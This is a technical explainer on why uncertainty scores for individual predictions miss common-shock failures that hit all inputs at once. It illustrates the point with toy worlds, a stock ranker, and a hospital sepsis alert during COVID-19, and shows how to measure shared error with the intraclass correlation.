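# Why uncertainty estimates for single inputs miss model failures that hit all inputs at once, and how to detect such failures

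## Errors that differ between inputs and errors with a shared cause

A machine-learning model takes an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, and returns a prediction. Developers often give each prediction a per-input uncertainty score, which estimates how likely the model is to be wrong on that input or how large its error will be. People use these scores to decide how to handle individual inputs. For example, a hospital can send the scans with uncertain predictions to a radiologist, and a fund can put less money into stocks with uncertain forecasts.

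Such scores suit errors that vary from input to input. If one scan is blurred and the next is sharp, a good score is higher for the blurred one. Other errors have a shared cause, such as a pandemic, a faulty software update or a turn in the stock market, which can make a model worse on all or most of its inputs at once. Such an event is a common shock, and a period in which a single cause makes the model worse in this way is a shared failure. Insurers have long had to distinguish these two kinds of loss. Losses from house fires in different towns mostly average out over many policies, but an earthquake damages thousands of insured houses in one night, and selling more policies in the same region increases the total loss. An insurer cannot tell from the average yearly loss per house which kind of risk it faces.

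### How to score a single input

The easiest score to obtain is the model's own confidence. An image classifier gives every possible label a probability, and one minus the highest probability is an estimate of the chance of error. Language models have several versions of this score. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes between the probability a model assigns to the words of its answer, the confidence it states when prompted ("I am 80% sure"), and cues such as hedging or refusal. These measures need not agree, and the same model can have reliable word probabilities but unreliable stated confidence.

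Disagreement within an ensemble is another common score. An ensemble is a set of models that developers train separately on the same data, usually from different random starting points. The more the members' answers for an input differ, the higher the score. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which sorts real astronomical detections from artefacts, uses the standard deviation of the members' probabilities as the score. But the members have learned from the same data and can all be confidently wrong together, as Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) point out in *Position*. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and tested them on a mixture in which one image in five showed house numbers instead. The ensemble's overall uncertainty tended to be higher on the house numbers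 than on the familiar photographs, but the disagreement between its members was not systematically higher.

An error predictor is a second model trained on the first model's past mistakes. In *When Alpha Breaks*, Sanderink (2026) built one for a model that ranks up to 100 US stocks by their expected return over the next 20 trading days. The error is the distance between a stock's predicted rank and its actual rank after those 20 days, so a stock predicted to be at the 90th percentile that finishes at the 40th has an error of 50 points. The error predictor learns to forecast this distance from the stock's features. Its forecasts had a rank correlation of about 0.16 to 0.19 with the actual errors, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. To get the final score, Sanderink subtracted an estimate of the distance that chance alone would produce. The relation is weak for any one stock, but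 when Sanderink sorted the predictions into five groups by score, the errors rose from each group to the next.

Numerical predictions can also come with a prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome with a stated frequency. For example, a 90% interval for tomorrow's temperature might run from 18 to 24 degrees. The width of the interval serves as the uncertainty score. Conformal prediction is a popular way to build these intervals. In its simplest form, it collects the model's errors on past cases, finds the size that 90% of them stayed under, and puts a margin of that size on either side of each new prediction. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution, but *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) notes that it requires exchangeability. This means that old and new cases must be so alike that their order carries no information, a condition that fails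 after a common shock.

### Noise and ignorance

Researchers divide the uncertainty behind these scores into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the thing predicted, such as the fall of a fair coin, and more examples of the same kind do not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and it normally shrinks as training data grow. The remedies differ. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend that a language model abstain when its uncertainty is aleatoric, and that its developers supply more data or better retrieval when it is epistemic.

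Whether variation looks like noise or pattern depends on what the model can observe. Ice-cream sales look noisy to a model without temperature data, but adding the temperature explains much of that noise. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can reduce supposedly irreducible noise. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) similarly explains that variation one model has to treat as noise can become structure in a richer model that tracks the hidden variables. The cause of a shared failure is often such a hidden variable, a condition of the whole day or month that no single input records.

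More data does not always reduce ignorance. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives the example of a coin that has been tossed and hidden. The training labels are random and unrelated to the coin, but the model must predict a label in a different situation, where the label is whatever the coin shows. A million more examples from the training situation leave the answer at fifty-fifty, while one example from the other situation settles it. Young also proves that when training brings every member of an ensemble to the best prediction the data allow, their disagreement falls to zero while the ignorance stays as large as before. A model trained only on data from calm markets may be in much the same position when predicting a crisis.

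### Calibration and AUROC

Two common tests of a per-input score measure different things. One is calibration, which checks whether scores match observed frequencies. For example, about 10% of the predictions given a 10% chance of error should be wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that calibration is a property of a population of predictions. A model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which answers are wrong.

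Even this modest property often fails. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 language models, all since superseded, and asked each for an answer and the probability that it was right. It marked the replies with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and honestly reporting 25% confidence scores 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The Brier score also rewards knowing the answer, so it doesn't measure calibration alone, but a model that scores worse than honest guessing has a problem with its stated confidence, whatever its accuracy.

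AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, raising them all by the same amount doesn't change it. A model can therefore get worse on every input while its scores still rank the inputs as well as before.

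AUROC can also be calculated across whole periods, such as days. For a monitor meant to find bad days, it is the chance that the monitor's signal is higher on a random bad day than on a random good one. A score with a high AUROC across inputs may have an AUROC of 0.5 across days, and the AUROC across days is the one that matters when deciding whether to use the model at all.

### The same score in two different worlds

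Suppose a model makes 100 predictions a day and is wrong on 10% of them in the long run. In world A, every prediction has a 10% chance of error, independently of the others. In world B, each day has a 90% chance of being good, with a 5% error rate, and a 10% chance of being bad, with a 55% error rate. The inputs give no indication of which kind of day it is, so in both worlds the model's best uncertainty estimate is a 10% chance of error for every input.

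| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on a given day | 10% | 5% (good day) or 55% (bad day) |
| Long-run error rate | 10% | 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10% |
| Score on every input | 10% | 10% |
| Calibrated over time? | Yes | Yes |
| Chance of 30 or more errors in a day | about 1 in 40 million | about 1 in 10 |

The last row follows from the binomial distribution. In world A, the chance of exactly *k* errors is the number of ways to choose *k* predictions out of 100, times 0.1 to the power *k*, times 0.9 to the power 100 − *k*. Summing this for *k* from 30 to 100 gives about 0.000000024, or one such day in more than 100,000 years. In world B, a bad day has 55 errors on average and fewer than 30 less than once in a million bad days, while a good day almost never has 30 or more. So the chance of 30 or more errors in world B is almost exactly the chance of a bad day.

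Over 1,000 days, both models make about 10,000 errors. In world A, the errors are spread fairly evenly, with between 4 and 16 on about 97 days in 100. In world B, about 5,500 of them fall on the roughly 100 bad days. A team that can catch and correct 20 errors a day would be overwhelmed about once every three and a half years in world A and about once every ten days in world B.

Calibration cannot distinguish the two worlds because it averages over all days. In world B, someone who knew each morning whether the day was good or bad could assign every input an error probability of 5% or 55% accordingly. Those scores would also be calibrated, and far more useful. The model does not have this information, so its average score is 10% every day, which gives an AUROC of 0.5 for detecting bad days. If the inputs really are alike on both kinds of day, no other summary of per-input scores can do better.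 The day's actual error count would have an AUROC of almost 1, but computing it requires the outcomes.

Uncertainty scores for single inputs don't show whether errors occur together. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen et al., 2021) illustrates this with a drawing that could be a rabbit or a duck. A network gives each label a probability of 50%. People may be split over the drawing, or they may all agree and the network has too little data to know which animal they see. The prediction for one label is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires predicting the labels that two people would give. If people are split, each of the four possible pairs of labels has a probability of 25%. If they agree, only "rabbit, rabbit" and "duck, duck" are possible, at 50% each.

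Worlds A and B differ in the same way. In world A, learning that one prediction was wrong leaves the chance of error on the others at 10%. In world B, it raises the chance of error on any other prediction from that day to 32.5%, because 55% of all errors come from bad days (0.55 × 55% + 0.45 × 5%). Osband and colleagues also prove that, in some problems, a model can score well on each single input even though actions based on its predictions are no better than random ones.

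The coverage of individual prediction intervals also doesn't determine how often all of them contain their outcomes. If two intervals each have 90% coverage and their misses are independent, both contain their outcomes 81% of the time. Without independence, the bounds in *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) allow anything from 80% to 90%, depending on how often the intervals miss together. For 100 such intervals, the range is 0 to 90%. *Calibrated Multivariate Distributional Regression with Pre-Rank Regularization* (2026) similarly concludes that calibrating each output of a model separately does not make the joint prediction reliable, because it ignores the dependence between outputs.

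### Regimes and kinds of shift

A regime is a stretch of time in which the relation between inputs and right answers stays roughly the same. The good and bad days of world B are two regimes that alternate at random. Real regimes usually last longer, and nobody observes them directly. Sanderink's stock ranker went through a change of regime. Its daily rank correlation, the agreement between the predicted and the realised order of the stocks on one day, had a median of about 0.09 through 2023. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026), a later paper on the same model, reports a median of 0.017 for the 14 months from January 2024, close to zero, which would mean no skill. Sanderink links the break to a rally in AI stocks and notes that market volatility, the usual warning signal in finance, gave little indication of it.

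A change of regime can affect the inputs (X), the right answers (Y) or both. *One or two things we know about concept drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) distinguishes these cases by which probability distribution changes. A change over time in the distribution of X is an input shift, also called covariate shift or virtual drift. A change in the distribution of Y for a given X is a concept shift, or real drift, though some authors reserve "concept shift" for abrupt changes of any kind. Both kinds of shift can be sudden or gradual, and old conditions can return, as they do with the seasons.

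*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) gives examples of both kinds of shift. A weather model trained on autumn data faces an input shift when it receives winter data, provided that the same readings still lead to the same weather. A model that diagnoses illness from symptoms faces a concept shift when a new strain appears and the same symptoms come to indicate a different disease. Input shifts and concept shifts often occur together.

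Strict concept shift is the extreme case, in which the right answers change but the joint distribution of the inputs does not. If a hundred stocks each looked the same as before individually but began to rise and fall together, a monitor that looked at all of them at once could detect the change. Under strict concept shift, even such patterns between inputs stay the same. World B has this kind of shift, which is harsher than most of what happens in practice.

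### The sepsis alert of April 2020

A shared failure occurred at the University of Michigan Hospital, which used a model from the software company Epic Systems to alert staff to patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reports that the hospital had to switch the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. COVID-19 had changed the mix of patients, which is an input shift. It had also weakened the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, which is a concept shift.

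*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. Between the three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case and the three weeks after, daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 while the number of patients in hospital fell from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Larger hospitals generally had an increase, while smaller ones varied more.

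These counts do not show how many alerts were wrong, because Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. They point out that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left sicker patients on the wards, so part of the increase may have been justified. The evidence that the model itself had got worse is the judgement of the clinicians, including the committee that withdrew it, whose chair co-wrote the letter. Nurses' complaints about too many alerts led to the pause, three to four weeks after Michigan's first COVID-19 admission. The nurses could notice a problem because the shift changed the number of alerts as well as their meaning, whereas in world B the model's output would have looked the same on bad days as on good ones.

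## Why scores for single inputs cannot reveal a shared failure

Two problems, often confused, keep per-input scores from revealing a shared failure. The first is that developers usually validate a score by checking whether it ranks the inputs within a period correctly, and this check ignores anything the inputs have in common. The second is that if good and bad periods bring the same inputs, no quantity computed from the inputs can distinguish the periods. Better tests can solve only the first problem.

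### The input part and the period part of an error

The error on input *i* in period *t* is the sum of four terms:

error(*i*, *t*) = average + input part(*i*) + period part(*t*) + noise(*i*, *t*)

The average runs over all inputs and periods. The input part is how much harder input *i* is than a typical one, and the period part is how much worse or better the model does on all inputs in period *t*. Noise is what remains. In world B, where the inputs are all alike and one day in ten is bad, the average is 10%, every input part is zero, and the period part is −5 points on a good day and +45 points on a bad one.

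Suppose a hospital's model reads three scans a week, and a faulty software update raises the chance of error on each scan by 30 percentage points.

| | Scan 1 | Scan 2 | Scan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty score, both weeks | 4% | 10% | 16% |
| Chance of error, ordinary week | 4% | 10% | 16% |
| Chance of error, week of the faulty update | 34% | 40% | 46% |

In the bad week, the score understates every risk by 30 percentage points and still ranks the scans correctly. Better scores would have been 34%, 40% and 46%, but any test based only on the ranking within that week would rate both sets of scores equally. Comparing the average score with the share of errors that week could distinguish them, given enough scans, but only once the outcomes are known.

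For a stock ranker, Sanderink computes a score by subtracting a baseline from an error predictor's forecasts. The baseline is the same for all stocks on a given day. Sanderink computed it once with hindsight and once from the data available at the time, and the two versions of the score ordered the stocks identically on every date. That is enough for Sanderink's purpose, which is to shrink positions in the 15% of stocks with the highest scores each day. But almost any baseline would have produced the same ordering, even one that was badly wrong about the day, unless it was high enough to push scores down to their floor of zero.

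Pooling predictions from many days into one test includes the period part but mixes it with the other part. In world B, a score equal to the day's true error rate (5% or 55%) has an AUROC of 0.75 over all predictions and 0.5 within any single day. A real score's pooled AUROC of 0.75 could come from either part, so each part needs its own test.

The period part can be small compared with the noise and still determine whether a model is worth using. For a ranking model with many inputs, the mean squared distance between predicted and actual rank is (1 − *r*)/6, where *r* is the daily rank correlation and ranks run from 0 to 1. The ranker's median daily correlation was 0.09 through 2023 and 0.017 afterwards. Those correlations correspond to root-mean-square distances of 39 and 40.5 percentile points, so the typical error on a stock grew by only 1.5 points even though the ranker lost most of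 its skill.

Few real shocks affect every input equally. If the faulty update ruined only the scans from one manufacturer's machines, the score would rank the wrong scans first, and a test of the ranking within that week could show it. So a poor result on such a test can signal trouble, but a good result doesn't rule out a shared failure.

A more general version of the split doesn't require the parts to add up. *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2023) compares two predictions of any bounded quantity that depends on the input and the right answer, such as a fixed model's error. One prediction uses the input and the time, and the other uses only the input. The best prediction from the input alone is the quantity's average over time for that input. An ideal per-input score for the error would equal this average, so the mean squared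 gap between the two predictions measures what the score has to miss.

In world B, if a wrong prediction counts as 1 and a right one as 0, the variance of a single error is 0.09. The kind of day accounts for 0.0225 of this, and noise within days accounts for the other 0.0675. Even a perfect per-input score therefore misses a component that makes up a quarter of the variance.

### Why averaging the scores need not help

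Even if nobody has tested a score for the period part, the score might contain it, so an operator could monitor the average of the day's scores. In *When Alpha Breaks*, Sanderink had already found that such pooled scores did not reliably detect failures of the whole stock ranker, but had no proof that they could not do so.

A shared failure stays hidden because the score depends on the input alone, it averages over past regimes, and the inputs have not changed. An equal effect on every score would not hide it. If dirt on a camera lens blurs every photograph and raises every score by 10 points, the order of the scores stays the same, but their average rises by 10 points and the problem is easy to see.

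In Sanderink's later paper, an ideal error predictor averages the expected errors for an input across past regimes, weighting each regime by the share of similar training inputs that came from it. Suppose a sepsis alert for patients with a fever and a fast pulse is wrong 20% of the time in ordinary months and 60% of the time during an epidemic, and 5% of such patients in the training data came from epidemic months. The score is then 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 60% = 22% in every month, which is about right in ordinary months but 38 percentage points too low during an epidemic.

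The score changes if the inputs contain a clue to the regime. Suppose they also include the number of respiratory patients admitted that week, and today's number is ten times as likely in an epidemic month as in an ordinary one. The weight on the epidemic rises from 5% to about 34%, and the score rises from 22% to about 34%. A stronger clue would bring the score closer to 60%. But if the training data contained no epidemic, the predictor has no epidemic rate to include in its average, however strong the clue.

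Seven of the 14 features Sanderink gave the error predictor, including the market's recent return and volatility, describe the market as a whole and have the same value for every stock on a given day. The predictor could therefore raise all its scores together on a turbulent day. This helps only if the model fails when markets are turbulent, and volatility gave little indication of the break in 2024.

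### A limit on every detector built from the scores

Sanderink turns this argument into a bound. Suppose each period belongs entirely to either a good regime or a bad one. A detector receives all the scores from a period and either raises an alarm or doesn't. Its balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad periods with an alarm and the share of good periods without one. Guessing gives 50%, however rare the bad periods are.

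The bound depends on how different the inputs are in the two regimes. The relevant distribution is the joint one, which covers the whole cross-section (all the inputs of one period) and includes any dependence between them. The total variation distance *d* between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For example, if the event "more than 60 of the 100 stocks rose last month" has a probability of 30% in the good regime and 50% in the bad one, then *d* is at least 0.2. The bound is:

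balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + *d*)/2

The proof has two steps. The first is a classical result known as Le Cam's two-point test, after the statistician Lucien Le Cam. Let *A* be the set of all score patterns that trigger the alarm. The detector catches a bad period with probability P(*A* | bad) and gives a false alarm in a good one with probability P(*A* | good). Its balanced accuracy is therefore

½ × [P(*A* | bad) + 1 − P(*A* | good)] = ½ × [1 + P(*A* | bad) − P(*A* | good)].

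The best detector uses the *A* that maximizes the difference between the two probabilities. This maximum is, by definition, the total variation distance between the score distributions in the two regimes. Randomizing the detector's decisions cannot increase this maximum, because it only averages over several choices of *A*.

The second step uses the data-processing inequality, the result that processing data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. A fixed function computes the scores from the inputs, so every event about the scores is also an event about the inputs. For example, "the mean score is above 20%" is the same event as "the inputs produce a mean score above 20%", so both have the same probability. The largest difference in probability over events about the scores therefore cannot exceed the largest over all events about the inputs, which is *d*. Substituting this into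 the formula from the first step gives the bound.

An equivalent statement is that the false-alarm rate and the rate of missed bad periods add up to at least 1 − *d*:

| Distance *d* | Best possible balanced accuracy | False-alarm rate plus miss rate | False-alarm rate if the detector catches 70% of bad periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | at least 100% | at least 70% |
| 0.1 | 55% | at least 90% | at least 60% |
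| 0.6 | 80% | at least 40% | at least 10% |

If one day in ten is bad, 1,000 days contain 100 bad ones. A detector that catches 70 of them also raises at least 540 false alarms when *d* is 0.1, and at least 90 when *d* is 0.6. Even at a distance of 0.6, false alarms can outnumber correct ones.

When *d* is 0, the scores have the same distribution in both regimes. The mean score is then as likely to be higher in a random bad period as in a random good one, so its AUROC for telling the two apart is exactly 0.5. The same is true of the median, the spread and any other summary of the scores. Sanderink illustrates this with a fixed set of photographs whose labels change while the scores stay the same.

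More inputs help only if their joint distribution differs between the good and bad regimes. Otherwise, *d* stays at 0 for any number of inputs. Suppose each input has a yes-or-no feature that is "yes" with probability 50% in the good regime and 55% in the bad one, independently of the other inputs. With one input, *d* is 0.05 and the best balanced accuracy is 52.5%. With 100 inputs, *d* is about 0.38 and the best balanced accuracy is 69%. With 10,000, a detector can be right almost every time. If the inputs are correlated, as stocks are, extra inputs may help much less.

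The bound holds even for a detector that knows both distributions exactly. In practice, nobody has a description of the next bad regime. A large *d* doesn't guarantee success. If every scan after the faulty update had a new version number in its file, that number would separate the two regimes perfectly, but a score that ignores it would not change.

### Drift statistics, disagreement and monitors that run for many days

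The only property of the scores that the proof uses is that a fixed function computes them from the inputs, so the bound also applies to every other signal computed this way.

A drift statistic, for example, measures how far the features of recent inputs have moved from those of a reference period, so it depends only on the inputs. Disagreement between two fixed models, a fixed model's average confidence, and the number of alerts it raises also depend only on the inputs, because the inputs determine each model's output. The number of sepsis alerts could change in 2020 only because the inputs had changed.

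Monitors that run for many days are subject to the same limit. A common type, the CUSUM (cumulative sum), adds up how far a signal has exceeded its normal level and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. For such a monitor, *d* is the distance between the distributions of sequences of days. This distance can be much larger than the distance for a single day, because small differences accumulate over days just as they do over inputs. The monitor can also detect a change in how one day's inputs depend on the previous day's, even if each day looks normal on its own. But if the sequences of inputs have the same distribution in both regimes, monitoring for longer doesn't help tell the regimes apart.

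*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) tested a set of such signals in two fields. When only the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, none of the signals changed at all in any time window. Identical inputs have to produce identical signals, so this result confirms that the software works as intended but is hardly independent evidence for the limit.

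*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that estimating an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data without outcomes requires assumptions about how the data have shifted. Together with the old labelled data and the new inputs, these assumptions must leave only one possible relation between the new inputs and their correct answers. Otherwise, different relations could fit the same observations and imply different accuracies. So no method works for every kind of shift.

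People who estimate a model's accuracy on new inputs usually assume that only the inputs have changed, and that the relation between inputs and right answers is the same. This assumption makes estimation possible where the old data cover the new inputs, but it also rules out concept shift in advance. An estimate of 90% accuracy that relies on it is therefore no evidence that the right answers are still the same.

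### What the bound does not rule out

A *d* of 0 corresponds to strict concept shift. If only the correlations between inputs change, *d* is above 0 and a detector can do better than chance.

Suppose two stocks each have a 50% chance of rising in a given month. They move independently in calm markets and always move together in a crisis. Each stock by itself looks the same in both regimes. But the two move in the same direction 50% of the time in calm markets and 100% of the time in a crisis, so *d* is 0.5 and a detector that sees both stocks can reach a balanced accuracy of at most 75%. With ten stocks, the chance that all of them move together in calm markets is 1 in 512, so a detector can be right almost every time.

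Scores can preserve this information. If a rising stock scores 10% and a falling one 30%, the long-run average is 20% in both regimes. With ten stocks, however, the daily average is usually near 20% in calm markets and always 10% or 30% in a crisis, when the stocks rise or fall together. An operator who watches only for a high average would miss half of the crisis days, but could catch them all by also watching for unusually low averages. Sanderink therefore notes that the theorem does not rule out detection when correlations change.

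The proof also treats the error predictor as a fixed function, but Sanderink refits it every month on past errors, so later scores partly depend on outcomes from earlier months. The bound still holds within each month. Across months, any extra ability to tell regimes apart must come from changes in the fitted predictor.

Information that arrives this way is late, and averaging dilutes it. If the error rate was 10% in each of 99 past months and 55% in the latest one, the average over all 100 months is 10.45%. Giving recent months more weight would make the average reflect the change sooner. The bound also doesn't apply to disagreement between an old model and one retrained on recent outcomes, because that disagreement depends on outcomes as well as inputs.

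Information from outside the inputs can also reveal a shared failure. A team may identify the bad week immediately from a supplier's notice of a software update, although nothing in the scans reveals it. If the kind of day in world B were recorded somewhere, adding it to the inputs would raise *d* from 0 to 1. The bound applies to a particular set of inputs, and a team can look for more inputs. Sanderink's conclusion that a monitor must use outcomes is similarly limited to cases where the only alternatives are signals computed from the model's inputs. It also doesn't guarantee that a monitor using outcomes will work well.

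The bound applies to long-run performance, so a signal can exceed it by chance in a short test. With 20 good days and 20 bad ones, all independent, a useless signal has an AUROC above 0.6 about one time in seven.

### Real and virtual drift

The core of this result is old. Sanderink calls the case where *d* is 0 "folklore" and claims novelty mainly for applying the result to small groups of correlated stocks. The idea comes from research on concept drift, which studies data whose distribution changes over time.

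Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, distinguish real drift (concept shift) from virtual drift (input shift) using the example of a program that selects property news for a reader looking for a flat. If the news site gets a new editor, the style of the articles changes but the reader's interests don't, which is virtual drift. If the reader buys a home and starts planning a holiday, articles about holiday homes become relevant and those about ordinary houses stop being relevant. This is real drift, and it can happen even if the articles stay the same. They describe real drift as "not visible from the input data distribution" and note that methods for handling it typically rely on feedback about the model's performance.

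According to the survey, "virtual drift" originally meant an apparent change that arises because the data describe the situation incompletely, while reality stays the same. The drift in world B is real in today's sense but could be virtual in the original sense, because adding the kind of day to the inputs would leave a fixed relation between inputs and error rates. So whether an event counts as real or virtual drift can depend on which variables the model receives.

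*Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains that monitoring methods that don't use outcomes track the inputs instead, on the assumption that the right answers tend to change when the inputs do.

Better statistical tests would not remove this limit. Hinder, Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Towards Non-Parametric Drift Detection via Dynamic Adapting Window Independence Drift Detection (DAWIDD)*, show that drift is present exactly when the data depend on time, so one can look for drift with a standard test of independence between the data and time. General-purpose detectors can find input drift given enough data, so their failure under strict concept shift is not due to weak tests.

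Real drift is harder to establish, even when the outcomes are known. Hinder and colleagues (2023) show that real drift is present exactly when the right answer depends on time even after the input is known. No test for this kind of conditional dependence works for all distributions. Many methods therefore monitor the model's error instead, but Hinder and colleagues prove that the error of a model of limited complexity can stay the same during real drift and can change without it.

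A simple model can illustrate both cases. Suppose it must answer "yes" to everyone or "no" to everyone, and "yes" is right for 70% of people. If the other 30% are the young one year and the old the next, the right answers have changed, but "yes" is still the best choice and its error rate is still 30%. Now suppose "yes" is always right for adults and "no" is always right for children. If the model answers "yes" and its users change from adults to children, its error rate rises from 0% to 100%, even though the right answer for each group has stayed the same.

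A rise in the error rate shows that the model is doing worse, but not whether the right answers have changed. To find out, Hinder and colleagues recommend first running a general drift test on inputs and outcomes together to date possible changes, and then testing whether the relation between inputs and outcomes changed on those dates.

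## Measuring how much of a model's error is shared

A team that keeps its model's past predictions and their outcomes can measure how much of the error is shared. It groups the predictions by period, such as by day, and splits the total variance of the error into two parts. The between-period variance describes how much the model's underlying error rate changes from day to day. The within-period variance describes how much single errors vary around the rate for their own day.

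The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that lies between periods:

intraclass correlation = between-period variance / (between-period variance + within-period variance)

Medical researchers use the same measure for patients at the same doctor's practice. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains that the value is close to zero if a measurement varies across patients regardless of their practice. The value would be 1 if the measurement depended only on the practice.

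In world B, the kind of day accounts for 0.0225 of the total variance of 0.09, so the intraclass correlation is 0.25, compared with 0 in world A.

The intraclass correlation is also the correlation between the errors on two inputs from the same period, because the two errors share only the period part. This gives a quicker way to calculate that, after one error in world B, another prediction from the same day has a 10% + 0.25 × 90% = 32.5% chance of also being wrong.

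### Estimating the intraclass correlation from past errors

The variance of the daily error rates overstates the between-day variance, because daily rates also vary by chance. In world A, the rate has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points even though nothing is shared. The usual estimator corrects for this by comparing two quantities. With *m* predictions in each period, they are:

- *B*, which is *m* times the variance of the period averages
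- *W*, which is the average of the variances within the periods

estimated intraclass correlation = (*B* − *W*) / (*B* + (*m* − 1) × *W*)

If errors are independent, *B* and *W* are equal on average, so the estimate is close to 0. In world B, *W* averages 0.0675 and *B* averages 0.0675 + 100 × 0.0225 = 2.3175, so the formula gives 2.25 / 9 = 0.25.

Suppose a model makes ten predictions a day and has 1, 0, 1 and 6 errors on four days. Then *B* is 0.733, *W* is 0.117 and the estimate is 0.35. Without the fourth day, *B* is 0.033, *W* is 0.067 and the estimate is −0.05. A true share of variance cannot be negative, so a slightly negative estimate means that the data show no sign of shared error. The fourth day accounts for the entire result, which is typical when shared failures are rare.

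*Neighborhood clustering of non-communicable diseases* cites evidence that the estimator performs well for both yes-or-no and numerical errors. If the periods contain different numbers of predictions, *m* can be the average number per period, as in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes*. The estimate tends to be somewhat too low in small samples, according to *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient*.

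*Analysing cluster randomised controlled trials using GLMM, GEE1, GEE2, and QIF* describes another version for yes-or-no outcomes, on the log-odds scale, which replaces the within-period variance with the constant π²/3. World B has a value of about 0.21 on that scale and 0.25 on the ordinary one, so a comparison between two models should use the same scale for both. The calculations below need the ordinary scale.

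The number of periods limits the precision of the estimate. Twenty days of records from world B have a 12% chance of containing no bad days. The estimate would then be close to 0, even with a million predictions a day. A cause that has never occurred in the records contributes nothing to the estimate.

### Choosing the error and the groups

The total error and the error that the per-input scores fail to predict can have different intraclass correlations. Suppose a hospital's scans are blurrier at weekends, so the error rate rises from 10% to 20% and the average uncertainty score rises by the same amount. The errors are correlated within days, but the scores already reflect the increase. Subtracting each prediction's score from its error (1 for wrong, 0 for right) and recalculating the intraclass correlation shows how much shared error the scores missed. The total error still matters for staff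 planning, because someone has to correct the weekend's errors whether or not the scores predicted them.

The intraclass correlation also depends on the length of the period. In world B, each day is good or bad independently of the others, so grouping five days into a week puts mostly unrelated predictions together and lowers the correlation from 0.25 to 0.05. If good and bad conditions lasted for months, grouping by week would leave it at about 0.25. Comparing several period lengths gives a rough idea of how long the shared causes last. Predictions can also share a cause without sharing a date, so it's worth grouping them by scanner, supplier or software version as well.

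Errors can be dependent even when their intraclass correlation is near 0. If a software update raises a model's error on scans from one manufacturer and lowers it equally on scans from another, the average error stays the same and the correlations cancel. *Residual Correlation as a Diagnostic for Joint-Uncertainty Gains from GP Coregionalisation* (2026) describes this problem for a related test, which uses the correlation between the errors of separately fitted models to judge whether a joint model would help. The test uses one correlation matrix for all inputs, so it can miss nonlinear dependence and correlations that differ between inputs and cancel when pooled. Repeating the calculation within each group of similar inputs, here the scans from each manufacturer, would reveal the update's effect.

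### What correlation does to an average

The intraclass correlation determines how much a period's average error varies. Suppose *N* quantities each have the same variance, and every pair has the same correlation. The variance of their sum contains *N* variances and *N* × (*N* − 1) covariances, each of which equals the variance times the correlation. Dividing by *N*² gives:

variance of the average = variance × [1/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*) × correlation]

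The expression in brackets is 1/*N* when the correlation is zero, so enough inputs can make the average as precise as one likes. When the correlation is positive, the expression never falls below the correlation, however large *N* is.

For 100 predictions in world B, the expression is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.25 = 0.2575. The daily error rate therefore has a variance of 0.09 × 0.2575 = 0.0232 and a standard deviation of 15.2 percentage points. The number of errors a day averages 10, with a standard deviation of 15.2, compared with a standard deviation of 3 in world A.

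The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise average. It is one divided by the expression in brackets:

| Number of inputs | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| 84 | 46 | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 4 |

This affects ordinary accuracy estimates. A team that tests a model on 10,000 predictions from 100 days of world B might report an error rate of 10% with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. That standard error would be correct if the predictions were independent, but the true one is 1.5 points, about five times as large.

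Even a small correlation matters when there are many inputs. With 84 inputs, a correlation of 0.012 between their errors doubles the variance of the average error. For a ranking model, a simple check is to compare the variance of its daily rank correlation with the variance expected by chance. If 84 stocks moved independently, the standard deviation of the daily rank correlation would be about 0.11. Sanderink's figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.2, so the variance is roughly three times as large. Changes of regime could explain this excess, but so could days on which all the chip makers fall together after the model ranked them highly.

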